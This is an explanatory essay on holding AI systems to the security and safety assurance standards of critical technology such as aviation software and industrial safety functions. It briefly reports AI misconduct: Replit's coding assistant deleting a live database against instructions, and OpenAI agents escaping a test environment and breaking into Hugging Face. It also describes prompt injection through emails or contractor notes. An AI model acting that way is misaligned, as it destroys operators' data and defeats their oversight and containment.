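# Holding AI systems to the security standards of critical technology, and what their complexity adds

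## What security scrutiny of critical technology consists of

Critical technology is technology whose failure or compromise can kill people or stop an essential service, such as flight controls, railway signals, reactor protection systems and power-grid controllers. Its makers and operators usually have to show that it is fit for use before anyone relies on it. Producing and checking that evidence is called assurance. Assurance can lead to a well-supported belief that a system is fit for use, but it cannot guarantee it. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist Rushby (2015) explains that an engineer would have to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, with only finite time and money to do so.

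Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether the cause is a worn part, a design mistake, an operator's slip or an attack. Security is protection against people who try to misuse, damage or steal from a system. The two only partly overlap. A thief who copies a customer list causes a security failure that injures nobody, while a corroded valve can kill someone without an attack.

A security failure can lead to a safety failure. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a requirement that software must shut down a reactor when its pressure gets too high. A sensor measures the pressure, a dedicated controller compares it with a limit, and a valve closes when the pressure passes that limit. In an invented extension of this example, an intruder gets into the computer that engineers use to configure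 the controller and doubles the limit. So far the plant has had only a security failure, and production continues with no alarm. Weeks later a cooling pump stops and the pressure climbs past the old limit. Every other component works exactly as configured, so the valve stays open and the vessel bursts.

Safety standards mostly leave out deliberate attacks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells aircraft makers to allow for external events such as icing, lightning and bird strikes, but the definition of these events in its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) excludes sabotage. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, requires developers to consider malevolent action when they analyse hazards, but leaves the rest to separate security standards. The scrutiny of critical technology therefore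 consists of two bodies of work, one on safety and one on security. The well-known failure probabilities come from the safety work and describe faults that occur by chance. They don't account for an attacker, who can choose when to act and can disable a system and its backup together.

### Criticality levels

Before engineers build a system, they assign it a criticality level based on the consequences of its failure. The level determines how much evidence the system requires. Examining an airliner's seat-back screens as closely as its flight controls would waste effort that the flight controls need.

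Aviation scrutiny starts with the "failure condition", a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all pitch control. The FAA sorts these conditions into five classes by severity and sets a permitted probability for each. The companion document for software, DO-178C from the standards body RTCA, has levels from A to E. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study of DO-178C, that the level depends on the worst effect misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. Each level has a number of objectives that the developer must demonstrate. The counts of objectives below come from Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, and Rushby gives the same figure for the top level.

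| Class of failure condition | Worst effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
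| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) has a surprisingly homely origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, working on the certification of Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That left one per ten million hours as the ceiling for all such accidents together. Analysing every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

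10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷, and 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The target thus applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shortens it to one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which makes the original allowance for a whole aircraft sound a hundred times stricter than it was. Meeting the target is also not enough, because under the FAA's rules no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and such calculations supplement engineering judgment without replacing it.

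The one-in-a-billion probability and Level A share a row in the table because the same severity class determines both, but the probability is not a permitted failure rate for the software. Unlike wear in a bearing, a programming mistake is present from the first day and takes effect when particular inputs trigger it. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, and no test programme could run for the billions of hours needed to demonstrate such a low failure rate. Developers therefore show how carefully they looked for mistakes, and the objectives set how much care is required.

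Industrial plants use a different scale, the four safety integrity levels (SILs) defined in IEC 61508, with SIL 4 the strictest. A SIL applies to one safety function, such as the high-pressure shutdown, not to the whole plant or controller. Lundteigen gives two sets of limits, and which set applies depends on how often the plant needs the function.

| Level | Needed less than once a year: probability of failing when needed | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
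|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A shutdown function with a failure probability of 0.005, which falls within SIL 2, may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. If pressure runs too high about once a year, the function will fail to stop it about once in 200 years.

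A SIL cannot be converted into an aviation class, because severity alone decides the aviation class, while a SIL measures how much risk a function has to remove. Analysts estimate the risk without the function, compare it with the risk that the authorities or the company will accept, and base the SIL on the difference. A function that protects against a deadly hazard can therefore have a modest SIL if other barriers already reduce the risk. On both scales, a higher grade requires more work as well as a lower probability of failure. At SIL 3 and 4, a developer who skips automated checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language has to explain why, while at SIL 1 and 2 the standard doesn't recommend this checking. Lundteigen explains that a grade is used alongside the probability because the probability leaves out some kinds of failure and rests on uncertain data.

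### The evidence

Much of the evidence these schemes demand is a response to the arrival of software. Before the 1980s, Lundteigen recounts, plants built their shutdown logic from electromechanical relays, which engineers found comparatively easy to understand and verify. Many distrusted the programmable controllers that came next, because software was harder to inspect, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, people could change it too easily, and the profession had no agreed way of building it well. Industry bodies developed a response over the following years and published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998.

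Scrutiny starts with written requirements, which state what the system must do and how dependable each safety function has to be. They are meant to expose gaps and misunderstandings before anyone builds the wrong thing, which experience in aviation suggests is the mistake to worry about. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software then carried out.

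Tracing connects each requirement to its design, code and tests. In Lundteigen's example, the requirement about high pressure is linked to a named controller, then to a pressure sensor on one channel of an input card and a valve on one channel of an output card. Reviewers can follow such links from a requirement to check that it was implemented and tested, or from a function back to check that someone asked for it. An extra function is a latent fault in a safety system, and to a security reviewer it may be a back door.

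Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. According to an FAA report on aviation software, it is used to assess how complete the tests are and to help show that the program contains no unintended function. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or something that should not be there. The most critical aviation software must meet a demanding version called modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "shut down if the pressure is high and the system is not in maintenance mode", three tests are enough: high pressure in normal running (shutdown), low pressure in normal running (no shutdown), and high pressure in maintenance mode (no shutdown). The first test alone would run the shutdown command but would not catch a program that ignores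 maintenance mode. This kind of coverage provides little information about a learned model, because almost any input runs through the same code.

Independent verification catches mistakes that authors tend to miss, including assumptions they never noticed making. Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that in aviation, some objectives require someone other than the author to verify a requirement or piece of code. The process industry also uses functional safety assessments, in which reviewers, often from an outside company, spot-check the main documents and interview the people responsible. One assessment is mandatory before start-up, and others follow at intervals during operation.

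All this evidence describes one version of a system, so developers also have to control changes. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for a change impact analysis whenever someone modifies previously approved software. The analysis identifies what changed, what else the change affects, and which checks the developer must repeat, so that a small repair doesn't break something elsewhere unnoticed. The guidance mainly addresses accidents, but it also helps with security. Software that technicians load into an aircraft in service needs protection against corruption, and they must be able to verify its part number afterwards. In the invented pressure-vessel case, a routine comparison of the running configuration with the approved one would have exposed the altered limit.

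Incident reporting lets operators and developers check the assumptions behind an approval against what happens in use. Plant operators record and classify failures, then use them to recalculate the failure probability of each safety function. If the result no longer meets the required safety integrity level, they replace equipment or test it more often. Aviation developers who want to reuse old software must first review its service difficulties and open problem reports, and plan a fix for anything that affects safety. Even years of trouble-free service in one aircraft are weak evidence that the software will be safe in another where it will receive different inputs.

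### What an AI system is made of

An AI system is mostly ordinary software with one unusual part, the trained model. A model is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. Programmers choose the form of the calculation, but a training procedure sets the numbers in it, called weights, by repeatedly adjusting them until the outputs fit a large body of examples. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case from aviation, in which networks were trained to advise pilots on avoiding a collision. The horizontal version takes inputs such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, and gives one of five answers, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The best designs had three to five inner layers of roughly 50 to 100 units each. They reproduced at least 97% of the decision table that served as their specification,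 and the engineers put the remaining cases in a separate lookup table that takes precedence over the network.

Nobody wrote the wrong answers in that remaining few percent, and nobody can find them by reading the weights. The same is true of a language model, which learns to continue text and is vastly larger, with billions of weights or more. It produces probabilities for what comes next, and the software around it often draws from them at random, so the same request can lead to different answers. The weights are stored as a file, so someone who copies it has the model, and someone who alters it can change the model's behaviour without touching the code.

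Conventional software around the model gathers the input, passes it on, and displays, filters or stores the output. The usual kinds of evidence apply to this code. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, is harder to classify. It contains standing instructions from the operator, the user's request, and often documents or search results. It serves as a configuration file but is written in prose, and its wording can have effects that its author did not intend. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's reliability partly by whether it handles "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" equally well.

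An agent also has tools, which are programs the model can call to search a database, send a message or make a payment, and permissions, which determine what those programs may do on its behalf. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Using an account without permission to delete the database would have made the deletion impossible, whereas the instructions in the prompt only made it less likely. Two agents with identical weights can therefore deserve very different criticality levels if their tools and permissions differ.

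Existing standards have only begun to accommodate AI systems. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI, according to Lundteigen. Lundteigen points out that training data replace an explicit specification and that reviewers cannot check a trained system the way they check conventional code. The next edition is due in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and the draft clarifies how AI falls within the standard's scope. In aviation, Christensen and colleagues report that developers have used conventional assurance for a few learned components, including a runway-sign classifier, up to Level C, but they consider standard verification methods insufficient for Levels A and B.

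## The case for and against holding AI to the same standard

### AI as software

Standards bodies are still working out how to accommodate learned components, but many of the duties that bind ordinary software can apply to AI without new or revised standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps operators of essential services in the United States defend their systems, argued for equal treatment in 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring describe AI as software that does "fancy data processing". They argue that its makers should therefore treat their customers' security as a core business requirement from the first design to the end of the product's life, and should ship products that are secure without extra setup or cost.

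Much of what Lai and Spring ask for is routine. A program that loads a model file should resist malicious code hidden in the file. A flaw in an AI product should get a public reference number, as flaws in other software do. The list of components that comes with a product should include the model and the data it depends on. They complain that AI engineers have too often skipped this work and left the repairs for later.

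They also claim, more strongly, that flaws specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure. For example, an attacker might alter an object's appearance so that a security camera's software overlooks it, but could also change the model's output by breaking into the computer that runs it. If that computer has a well-known, unpatched vulnerability, hardening the model gains the owner very little.

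This reasoning holds as long as the ordinary break-in is the easier route. It often is, but an agent that reads incoming email gives strangers another way in. In an attack called prompt injection, they can send the agent text that it follows as an instruction, without breaking into anything. The owner of such an agent can't wait to fix AI-specific flaws until everything else is finished. The argument also covers only attacks, but a model can misread an image even on a secure computer. Lai and Spring concede that some practices need adapting to AI and that some AI-specific problems will remain once engineers have done the ordinary security work.

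Existing law applies to AI in a similar way. In *Slippery slop*, Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that AI companies are already subject to product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and that several judges have let such lawsuits past the initial stage. Khan also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing. Liability, unlike assurance, mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed.

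### Judging AI by its function

Aviation sets software levels by the consequences of failure, whether a programmer wrote the logic or a training procedure produced it. Brian Williamson, a technology-policy consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, wants existing safety standards to apply in this way "irrespective of whether AI is used or not". Developers would not face weaker requirements because their technology is new, and regulators could not add requirements merely because a product contains a model.

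In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of this already happens, because most high-risk sectors have heavy regulation that applies whether or not they use AI. Aviation, for example, has held AI to its existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage adoption, mainly because regulators can penalise companies that fall short. Their counterexample is social media, where regulators were slow to act on the AI algorithms that choose what people see. Harms are hard to trace back to a feed, and the industry had nothing like transport's century of safety standards. Judging AI by its function therefore produces strong scrutiny only where that function was already closely scrutinised.

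Another difficulty is that a scheme that grades one deployment at a time will miss the risk of a shared model failing everywhere at once. Suppose forty hospitals use the same language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. Each rates a failure as moderate because it could borrow staff from a neighbour for a day. If a faulty update reaches all forty on the same morning, no neighbour will have staff to spare.

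### Growing dependence and the cost of waiting

Operators of essential services have put off security before. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) recall that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They see the same pattern in the adoption of AI, with more at stake. A model failure at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, but the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a water utility may cut off the water supply. They want protections in place now, before AI is so embedded that changing course becomes too expensive. Travis Rosiek, an executive at Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, likewise argues in a commentary for SC Media that adding defences later multiplies their cost.

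Neither source quantifies the extra cost, so the case rests largely on the comparison with the internet. The comparison applies well to decisions that are hard to undo, such as connecting a controller to an outside network or dismissing the people who could run the plant by hand. It applies less well to detailed rules about models, because operators can replace a model fairly easily and the rules may be out of date within a year.

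AI and critical infrastructure also depend on each other. Pendleton and colleagues explain that AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, transport and communications, and that it needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run. A power cut could therefore disable tools that engineers rely on to restore power. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in when something goes wrong.

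Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) argues that, because of this dependence, the US president should designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. CISA's framework for choosing sectors adds three conditions: the sector must be a group of assets or systems with common functions, existing arrangements for managing its risks must be inadequate, and it must stand to benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

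To show dependence, the nonprofit cites a rise of almost 150%, to $675 million, in AI-related federal contracts in the year to August 2023. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week, and GitHub's report that Copilot writes an average of 46% of its users' code. These figures measure use, whereas the legal definition concerns what would happen if the systems stopped. An official who drafts letters with a chatbot every day could still write them without it. Banks' decade-long reliance on AI to detect fraud is better evidence, because few banks could replace it with staff at short notice. The extent of dependence is no clearer in Britain, where RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes limited visibility of where operators use AI and how much they depend on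 it.

Supporters of designating AI as critical infrastructure disagree about what to include. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include model developers, data centres, chip manufacturing and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes designating only AI data centres, as the seventeenth critical sector, with federal baselines for their physical security and cybersecurity. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead, but according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), this would be bureaucratically difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

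Designation would bring a lead agency, a defined membership and channels for sharing information about threats. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asks Congress to give the executive branch power to set security baselines, which suggests that designation alone would not supply them. Designation would mainly protect AI as something other people depend on. A designated data centre could run all year without interruption while a model inside it gave a train dispatcher bad advice. The dispatcher's employer would still need evidence that the model was fit for that job.

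The proposal is compatible with Lai and Spring's view that AI is just software. They are writing about how a company should build a product. Even if every company's engineering were sound, nobody would be responsible for a failure that spreads through several industries at once, so the proposal could still meet the requirement in CISA's framework that existing arrangements be inadequate.

### Objections on scope, cost and speed

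Most uses of AI are not critical, and it would be unreasonable to treat them all like reactor controls. Criticality levels answer this objection to a single standard, since a tool that suggests films would fall into the lowest level. Lai and Spring want secure design for "every model, every system, every time", but they mean ordinary good practice, which costs far less than producing the evidence for a flight control.

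The argument about delay is harder to answer. Williamson cites a finding that an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raises the risk of death by 17%, and a twelve-week delay by 26%, and argues that holding back AI that improves care will lead to deaths. Those figures measure the effect of delaying surgery, so they support Williamson only if the AI shortens the wait without introducing worse errors, which is what assurance is meant to establish. Still, an approval process that counts only the harm done by bad products will be too slow. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which meet resistance even though they are safer than human drivers.

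Heavy rules can also favour large firms. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (quoted in Willison, 2024) argues that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for how people use them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create such tools. He would instead regulate high-risk applications, such as those in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The American Security Project complains that overlapping rules slow the building of data centres and concentrate the market so much that one failure can have national effects. It also asks for federal security baselines, so it objects more to duplication than to scrutiny.

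Exempting small companies would ease the burden. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed mandatory requirements for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. Such a threshold makes sense for rules aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, but it would work poorly for rules on deployments, because a firm with ten employees can sell software that controls a dam.

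The fear that careful companies or countries will lose to reckless ones has a long history. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list races to the bottom on safety in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies cut corners because other people bore much of the cost of accidents, and the races ended once regulation made the companies bear it. They add that among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has pulled ahead, while Cruise, which deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. A handful of companies can't establish that markets reward caution, and since regulators took away Cruise's licence, the case is better evidence for enforcement than for markets rewarding safety on their own.

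*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. It measures success by net benefit, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and works through four scenarios with different levels of loss. Even a modest advantage in resilience could compound until a country overtook the winner of the initial development race. The scenarios can't show how likely that is, but they show that speed is worth less when accidents are frequent. *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from European and US law and rejects the idea that regulators must choose between safety and innovation.

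### Whether the old standards fit

Compliance can become an end in itself. Rosiek supports designation but warns against a "compliance ceiling" and thinks rigid checklists go out of date almost at once. Rosiek recommends flexible thresholds based on outcomes, such as strict limits on recovery time. As a sign of how fast attacks now move, Rosiek cites OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and carried out 17,600 actions in about four and a half days. Recovery targets work well for data and user accounts but are little help with physical damage, such as a burst pressure vessel. An operator that promises to recover within an hour also still has to show that it can.

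Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, describes a related problem in the assurance profession, where work can drift into producing documents instead of supporting sound judgement. Software that writes the documents may make this worse. Reviewers read a fluent safety argument, feel they understand it, and discover otherwise only when asked to explain it step by step. Bloomfield suggests that everyone involved in a decision should state what they understand about the system in a form that colleagues can challenge. The proposal is at an early stage and would be as useful for a conventional reactor control system as for an AI system.

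A harder objection is that "the same standard" may have no clear meaning for a learned system. Applied literally, the current edition of IEC 61508 rules out every learned component, however good. A structural coverage requirement would be too lenient, because a developer could reach full coverage of a model with a few tests and learn almost nothing from them.

The best reply is to keep the purpose of each requirement and change the method. Where structural coverage is uninformative, a model's developer should give reviewers other evidence about unintended behaviour. Conventional software is not fully understood either. Bloomfield cites a joint finding by CISA and three US defence and intelligence bodies that for decades investment in producing software has outstripped investment in understanding it, leaving operators unable to verify the systems they depend on.

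Some writers think holding AI to the same standard is not enough. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, called AI a critical technology whose responsible deployment would be unusually difficult. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could introduce unexpected kinds of failure in reactors and erode the skills of operators and regulators. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to attacks that existing federal frameworks do not anticipate, such as corrupting a model's training data. Checks for these problems would be added to the ordinary ones, so the concerns are mainly a reason to go beyond equal treatment rather than to reject it.

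The journalist Derek Thompson goes further, arguing that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies because its capabilities can emerge without its developers knowing. On this view, governments may need extraordinary powers, such as blocking companies from releasing products that are too dangerous.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view, that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. Methods may improve suddenly, but companies must still build products with them and organisations must change how they work, which takes decades. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because safety limited how far developers could expand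 each round of road trials.

This view implies regulating the use of AI more than its development, and placing most protections outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on defences such as email filters and staff training. Giving the model enough personal information to judge the sender's intent would violate least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires.

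*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay, replies to Thompson. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens those who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Certification of critical technology has only the first of these features, because the burden falls on the company whose product could cause an accident and the rules are made in the usual way. Someone can therefore reject Thompson's conclusion and still demand strict checks on an AI system in a power station.

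The follow-up also questions whether governments can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, since competitors match the leading models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. It recommends investing in resilience so that society can withstand misuse when it comes. In their November 2026 statement, Kapoor and colleagues make resilience central and treat alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, as one defence among several. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also criticise people who treat today's institutions as fixed and expect AI to fit them. Their position therefore supports holding AI to each sector's standards, but also reforming any standard that keeps out a safer option.

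The position depends heavily on careful adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential ones. Good engineering firms do work this way, but Pendleton and colleagues see AI spreading "at breakneck speed" with few guardrails. If they are right about critical infrastructure, competition may shorten the trial period unless a regulator enforces it.

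Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that they saw no sign of governments accepting more danger at home to help their AI industries win. Their analysis left out military AI, where such a sign soon appeared. In a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Civil nuclear power, which they did not exclude, is a closer test of their claim.

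### Pressure to loosen the rules

The US administration opposes strict regulation of AI in principle. President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*, and Khan quotes him promising "tremendous self-regulation" by the industry. But Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

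In practice the administration does intervene. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes export controls that the administration placed on a leading AI company with little justification, and an official's warning that it might do the same to companies that fail to "cooperate". Companies have no published threshold for judging when they have fallen short. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, looks for an approach between central licensing and laissez-faire. He argues that a single licensing body could not handle so wide a range of risks and would concentrate too much power, but that leaving AI alone is unlikely to work either.

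Demand for AI has become a reason to relax scrutiny of other critical technology. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes how this happened to nuclear power. AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional electricity by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt, and a nuclear project often takes ten to twenty years.

The White House responded in February 2025 with an executive order that gave the president's budget office oversight of agencies that had been independent, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A second order, in May, required the commission to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, even if the design had no safety record. Under a separate pilot programme, the Department of Energy lets companies build and operate reactors without a licence from the commission, and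 promises approved designs a fast track to a licence later.

The May order also called two foundations of radiation protection unscientific. The first, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that the risk from radiation rises in proportion to the dose, so half the dose brings half the added risk and no dose is entirely safe. The second, which follows from the first, is the principle of keeping exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", meaning that operators should go below the legal limit where they reasonably can. Critics of the model point out that evidence about low doses is uncertain. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have weighed the alternatives and kept the model, while the order offered no replacement.

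A deadline does not by itself make a reactor less safe, since a regulator can still refuse an application when time runs out. Guerra and Khlaaf report no accident or increased radiation dose that resulted from the changes. They do establish that a government with a strong interest in AI put pressure on safety thresholds and on the independence of the body that applies them. A related order required the Department of Energy to designate AI data centres at its facilities as critical defence facilities, and to set aside sites for reactors to power them. Calling AI critical can therefore bring it more protection and also become a reason to rush everything that supplies it. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* turns the argument into a policy demand.

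### The same rules, rigour or tolerance for harm

People who want AI to meet "the same standard" may be asking for the same rules, the same rigour or the same tolerance for harm. Suppose a plant owner wants a learned model to decide when to close a high-pressure valve, and the shutdown function must not fail more than once in every 200 times the plant needs it.

Applying the same rules means checking an AI system against the existing standard, clause by clause. That works for the software around the model, as Lai and Spring argue, but not for the model itself. Applying the same rigour requires reviewers to be as confident in the figure of one in 200 as they would be in a figure for conventional logic. They may need different tests, and more of them, to reach that confidence, so the same rigour can require different rules.

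Keeping the same tolerance for harm means the limit stays at one in 200 whatever technology does the job. Evidence about the model can show whether it meets that limit, but not whether the limit is right. Guerra and Khlaaf trace this distinction to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who formalised risk analysis for civil reactors in 1969 and separated the questions science can answer from those that depend on public values. Hegseth's memorandum openly raises the tolerance. The nuclear orders could also raise it if the commission abandons the linear model, while the 18-month deadline makes it harder to be rigorous.

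When AI replaces a person, "the same standard" could mean the one applied to people or the one applied to other machines, and people often forgive human errors that they would not accept from a machine. A self-driving car that crashes half as often as the average driver is safer than that driver but would fall far short of what aviation expects of an automatic system. Whoever approves such a system has to choose between those comparisons before deciding how much evidence to ask for.

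## Deciding how much scrutiny a particular deployment needs

A hypothetical water utility wants a language-model agent to sort its maintenance alarms and issue work orders. Sensors at its treatment works and pumping stations raise hundreds of alarms a day, many of them repeats, about worn bearings, hot motors, blocked filters and failing chemical pumps. A planner currently reads the alarms and writes orders that send crews to inspect, repair or switch off equipment. The utility needs a criticality level for this use of the model before it can decide how much evidence to demand.

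### A grading procedure

Grading starts with a list of everything the system can read or change. The list should come from the accounts and tools the agent actually has, because a project proposal usually covers only what the agent is supposed to do. Any text that outsiders can write, such as a contractor's note on a finished job, is a possible route for prompt injection. The list should also include indirect changes, since an agent with no connection to a pump can still stop it by sending a crew to switch it off.

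Someone who knows the plant then names the worst credible outcome, in enough detail to grade it. "A crew switches off the standby pump while the main pump is failing, and a district loses water pressure" is specific enough, while "the agent makes mistakes" is too vague. The loss of pressure is serious because it can let contaminated groundwater into the pipes. An outcome is not credible if it requires a long chain of unrelated bad luck, unless an attacker could arrange that combination of events.

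The next step is to ask whether staff can reverse that outcome, and how fast. An error stays harmless as long as

time to notice + time to undo < time until harm.

If a crew needs two hours to reach a pump, and a supervisor spots a wrong order after 30 minutes and cancels it in five, the pump is unaffected. If the crew is already on site, the same error may stop the pump. Some outcomes cannot be undone, such as illness from a contaminated pipe, even if the utility later flushes the pipe.

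The scrutiny a deployment needs also depends on whether a person acts on the output or the system acts alone. A person is a safeguard only if they have the information, time and authority to disagree. A planner who receives 240 draft orders in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, even without breaks, and will probably approve most of them on trust.

Next, the utility checks what else depends on the same model, since the model may fail in several places at once. Finally, it asks whether a simpler tool would do. A fixed rule that merges repeated alarms from one pump within ten minutes might leave the planner with much less to read, and an engineer can check such a rule completely. This question is best asked last, when the utility knows from the earlier answers how much scrutiny the AI version would need.

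Three grades are enough to turn the answers into a decision about scrutiny. A use is low-grade if staff can undo its worst credible outcome before anyone gets hurt or loses an essential service. It is medium-grade if it could contribute to such harm only when an independent safeguard also failed. It is high-grade if it could cause the harm without any other failure. Other barriers can lower the grade, as they can a safety integrity level, so the grade is only as reliable as the claim that those barriers are independent.

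### Guidance for operational technology

The most detailed official advice for a utility in this position is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies sort uses of AI by their layer in the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network.

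| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train models or reveal deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process or line | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervisory systems for a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
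| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows, analysis of plant and office data together |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant network pushes data out, so the AI system has no standing connection back in. This protects well against intruders, but a high level on the chart does not justify a low grade. The utility's agent would sit in the office network at level 4, but its work orders would still affect the valves at level 0 because a crew would carry them out.

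The agencies also list ten risks. Some, such as poor compatibility with old equipment, would apply to any new software. Others involve the operators. False alarms distract them and can lead them into further mistakes. Operators who rely on AI may miss dangers that the AI misses, and may forget how to run the equipment without it. The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. This warning concerns physical safety, so it does not rule out using a language model to summarise reports or schedule routine work.

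Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, and the judgement may need revising for some tasks. Better average performance isn't enough to overturn it, though. An operator has to show how rare the remaining errors are in that plant and what happens when one occurs.

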